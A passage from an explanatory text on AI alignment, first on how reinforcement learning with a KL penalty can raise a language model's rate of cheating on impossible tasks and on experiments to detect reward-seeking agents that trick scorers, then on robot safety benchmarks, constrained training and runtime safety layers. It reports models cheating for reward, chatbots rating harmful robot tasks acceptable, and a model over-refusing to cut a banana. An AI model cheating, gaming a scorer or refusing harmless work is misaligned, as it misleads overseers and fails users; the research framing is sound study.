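The formula for KL-penalised training suggests one way that more reinforcement learning could make a language model behave more like a classical agent. Suppose a pretrained model cheats once in 1,000 attempts at an impossible task, where cheating earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns nothing. If the penalty weight β is 0.5, training raises the rate of cheating to only 0.7%. If β is 0.1, which lets the policy move further from the pretrained model, the rate rises to about 96%, and the low initial rate hardly matters. But if honest work earns the same reward as cheating, the rate stays at 0.1% for any β.

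So heavier training should weaken habits learned from people wherever the reward favors doing so, which is close to Byrnes's claim about dilution. It wouldn't necessarily weaken them elsewhere, and the formula doesn't explain why the model cheats. Jose and Stastny's models cheated almost every time at the end of training, but the effects on their conduct differed greatly depending on the prompt. At that scale, at least, the meaning an action had acquired in pretraining still mattered after the reward had completely changed how often the model took it.

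A useful experiment would repeat the inoculation test with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. If the prompt gradually stops making a difference, the model is becoming more like an agent whose behaviour depends on the reward alone. Researchers could also check whether suppressing persona features still prevents misconduct in heavily trained models. If it doesn't, imitated characters no longer explain that misconduct.

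To test Turner's distinction, researchers would have to give a model tasks it can complete, and tell it truthfully that a certain shortcut will earn a high score without completing them and that the proper solution will score badly. A model that consistently took the shortcut, across many kinds of task and wording, would be a reward optimiser by his definition. Training a second model on text with no stories about reward-seeking AI would help show whether the behaviour came from reinforcement learning or from imitating those stories.

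Researchers could do the equivalent of moving the coin for agents like OpenAI's by separating the score from the reasons an agent might have for wanting it. They could run the same impossible tasks but tell the agents that nobody will score the results, or give agents full credit for reporting that a task is impossible. Agents that still tried to trick the scorer when they had nothing to gain from it would resemble the one that kept collecting keys after it had more than enough for every chest.

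## From safe answers to safe physical actions

A chatbot trained on people's preferences will probably say that nobody should hand a hot pan to a small child. A household robot built on the same model could still endanger the child. It may hand over the pan because it can't tell from its camera images that the pan is hot. It may say the handover is dangerous when asked, but do it when ordered to. Or it may decide to put the pan on the back of the stove, but swing it past the child's face on the way.

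### Hazards that nobody listed

Broad knowledge from language could make robots safer because it covers dangers that engineers might not think to list. A conventional safety system can stop a robot arm before it hits someone, but it may not stop the robot from gently handing someone a hot pan, since that involves no collision. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic safety" for common-sense rules against such dangers, such as keeping soft toys off hot stoves and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

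Researchers at Google DeepMind built a set of tests called ASIMOV. To get pictures of dangerous scenes without staging them, they started with ordinary images from robots and head-mounted cameras. A vision-language model proposed a risky change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited the image to show it. The vision-language model then wrote acceptable and harmful instructions for the new scene. Other questions came from reports of injuries treated in American hospitals. A model's score is how often its judgments about whether an instruction is undesirable match people's.

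Without any added rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers then added a "constitution", a list of rules, to the prompt. They generated the rules from the imagined dangers and had a language model look for cases where a rule gave the wrong result. For example, Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human, would rule out life-saving surgery, so the model amended it to allow for minimising harm.

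The best constitution's reported score of 84.3% includes a test in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad. In normal use, this constitution of almost 300,000 characters scored 87.7%, about four points more than the model scored without a constitution. Another constitution, with 929 characters, scored 88.8%. These small gains may be overstated, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. Most of the agreement therefore came from what the model had already learned, which supports the optimistic view of language knowledge.

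Rules can also make a model too cautious. In a live video demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) give a different reason for optimism in *A Call for Embodied AI*. They argue that alignment becomes more natural for agents that learn by interacting with the world, because adjusting an agent's goals is easier than editing huge datasets. They still expect such agents to need oversight. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is a reason not to rely on this argument.

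### Recognising danger on camera

ASIMOV's written questions describe the hazard, but a robot has to find it itself. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a second version of the benchmark, which uses written scenarios, generated videos of 5 to 10 seconds, and images paired with a statement of what a particular robot can safely handle. The table gives results for leading models of September 2025.

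| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct (average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | The same scenarios | 74% correct (top score) |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | The same scenarios | 66% correct (top score) |
| Recognise risks in video | 287 videos | Accuracy 27% below text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% below for GPT-5 |
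| Point only at objects or places the robot can safely handle | 164 images | Rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The drop on video is good evidence that a model can understand a danger described in writing and still miss it on video. The problem varies by model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller drop. The videos weren't filmed versions of the written scenarios, though, so some of the drop may come from differences between the scenarios.

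Timing is another difficulty. Jindal and colleagues asked models to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented each injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for a hand moving at one metre per second to travel 75 cm. The score did not account for how long the model took to answer. Smaller models, which could run on the robot itself and respond faster, were generally worse at recognising risks.

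Some dangers depend on the robot's body. One prompt explained that the robot's gripper was a simple clamp, so it couldn't lift objects whose off-centre weight would make them rotate out of its grip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to hold the object. A clamp would have the same problem holding a frying pan by the end of its handle, so advice meant for people may not apply to it.

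### A correct judgement and a wrong action

A model can also recognise a danger and still choose the wrong action. In one of Jindal and colleagues' examples, the robot had a sensitive gripper and was not allowed to touch anything hot from friction. The picture showed a climbing rope that was glowing and smoking. Before further training, the model wrote that the hot section was the part to avoid, then pointed at that section. It had misread a request for safe objects as a request for unsafe ones. A robot following this answer would have grabbed the hot rope.

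Wording can have a similar effect when no images are involved. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots to rate tasks for a robot, including 31 harmful tasks and ordinary jobs such as making coffee. They told the chatbots that the robot would receive accurate descriptions of what its cameras captured, so poor vision couldn't explain a bad rating.

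| Chatbot, December 2023 | Harmful tasks called acceptable | Harmful tasks called feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

All four models rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes, which describes such an act without naming it. All four also accepted a task that involved taking away people's mobility aids without permission. Recognising harmful labels offers limited protection because a robot is more likely to be told "give this to Emma" than "give a dangerously hot pan to a child".

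Azeem and colleagues count a system as unsafe if it fails on even one prompt. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to release a robot, but it doesn't measure how often the robot would cause harm. They ran each test once, with chatbots that are now old. The last column is also weaker evidence than the one before it, because a model can correctly rate a harmful act as feasible without judging it acceptable. When the prompt asked whether tasks were acceptable as well as feasible, errors of all kinds fell from about a fifth of ratings to about an eighth. So whether a model applies its knowledge of harm depends partly on whether the prompt asks about acceptability.

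The same study found discrimination in decisions that a designer might not think of as safety questions. An older GPT-3.5 model almost always preferred to ask a non-disabled person to cook dinner, even when the other person's disability did not affect their ability to cook.

The effect of text alignment on a robot's actions should depend on how the model controls the robot. If a robot-use agent refuses to write a command, the robot doesn't move. The link is weaker in a vision-language-action model. The people who compared chatbot answers never compared the model's movements, so their preferences can affect those movements only indirectly, through parameters used to produce both text and movements. Later fine-tuning on robot demonstrations may weaken even that influence, as Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting suggest. Demonstrations also mostly show robots doing what they were told,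 so they give the policy few examples of refusal.

This is a reason to expect a gap between words and movements, but none of these tests measures it directly. To do that, researchers would have to ask a model whether an instruction was safe, then give the same instruction to a robot running that model and record what it did. ASIMOV and the test by Azeem and colleagues record only ratings, answers or points on an image.

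Training a model to check objects against the rules before it points does help. Jindal and colleagues prepared 200 examples in which a model listed every object in an image and marked whether the rules allowed each one before pointing. They fine-tuned a Gemini robotics model on these examples and used reinforcement learning to penalise it for pointing at a forbidden object. It then broke the rules less often than any other model they tested, without a significant loss of pointing accuracy. The training and test images came from the same process, so the result doesn't show that this training would also work for a new kind of rule or for a moving arm.

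### A limit on expected harm

Even a robot that makes the right decision needs a motor policy that carries it out safely. Preference training usually reduces a whole run to a single score, in which speed and neatness can offset danger. Suppose a robot carrying the hot pan can take a short route past the child for a reward of 1, or a longer route for a reward of 0.8. It touches the child in 5% of runs on the short route and 0.1% on the long one. If each touch subtracts 3 points, the short route averages 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 and the long one just under 0.80, so the robot always takes the short route. It would switch only if the penalty were above about 4.1, and a higher reward for speed would raise that threshold.

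Constrained optimisation keeps harm separate from reward. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how SafeVLA, a method for training vision-language-action models, uses a constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_{j,t}\Big]\le d_j,\quad j=1,\ldots,m$$

Here $c_{j,t}$ is the cost of the j-th kind of harm at step t, and $d_j$ is the most the designers will allow on average. SafeVLA defines what counts as unsafe, sets up situations to provoke it, and turns the results into costs for training.

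If the limit in the example is one touch in 200 runs, or 0.5%, the best policy takes the short route about 8% of the time. A higher reward for speed wouldn't change that share. The designers still have to choose a limit, but "one touch in 200" is easier to discuss than "minus 3 points". With a hot pan, one in 200 is too many. A limit below 0.1% rules out both routes, and the robot shouldn't carry the pan near the child.

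The example also shows a weakness of the constraint. It applies to the average, so the best policy uses up the whole allowance by taking the dangerous route in some runs.

Training usually enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight λ that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_R(\pi)-\sum_j\lambda_j\big(J_{C_j}(\pi)-d_j\big)$$

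J_R and J_C are the expected reward and cost from the previous formula. In the example, λ would settle near 4.1, where the two routes are equally attractive. *VLSA* (2025) argues that safety trained this way remains a "soft objective", because nothing checks the robot's movements while it works. That criticism is fair, but λ, unlike a fixed penalty, adjusts until the policy meets the limit, at least when training succeeds.

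### Keeping the movement safe

*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that this approach often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its alternative trains a second network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training maximises the reward while the robot can, but concentrates on getting back to safety as it nears the point where it no longer can. If a robot arm is moving a pan towards a child too quickly to stop in time, it has passed that point before the pan touches anyone.

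Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* claims a 57% lower total safety cost on average, and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. If these figures hold up, making a model safer doesn't always make it less useful. But the figures come from a paper proposing a rival method, and a 57% reduction still leaves a good deal of unsafe behaviour.

The new network also depends on a vision-language model's ability to judge how safe a scene looks, which was the weakest ability in the ASIMOV videos. The model's scores serve as training targets, so people don't have to label every step. If the model can't tell that a pan is hot, the robot may learn to treat carrying it past a child as safe. Robometer gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, which shows how training can make such a mistake more common.

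A robot that learns about harm by trial and error may hurt people in the process, for example by burning a child. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore trains the policy on harm predicted by a video world model, so the protection depends on how accurate those predictions are.

*VLSA* proposes adding a separate layer that enforces limits while the robot runs, without retraining the policy. Such a layer could keep the gripper at least half a metre from any person, whatever the policy did, but that rule would also stop the robot from handing anyone a cup of water. The approach suits hazards that engineers can express as distances, speeds or forces, provided the sensors locate the person correctly. It is much less suited to hazards such as peanut allergies.

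Google DeepMind combines several of these methods. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes safety layers ranging from reasoning about whether an action is sensible to conventional collision avoidance. In July 2026 the company released a newer system in which a reasoning model directs a separate motor policy. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the reasoning model can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone gets too close. A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict if a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

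That brings the evaluation closer to action than asking a model for its opinion, because refusing a tool call can prevent a movement. But it doesn't test how safely the motor policy carries out a call that the reasoning model has approved. *ARC* (2026), which promotes its own certification scheme, also points out that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't certify a complete robot or determine what it may do at a particular site.

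Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring for people. It also tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including in settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Those settings would probably include a kitchen where a small child is near a hot pan.
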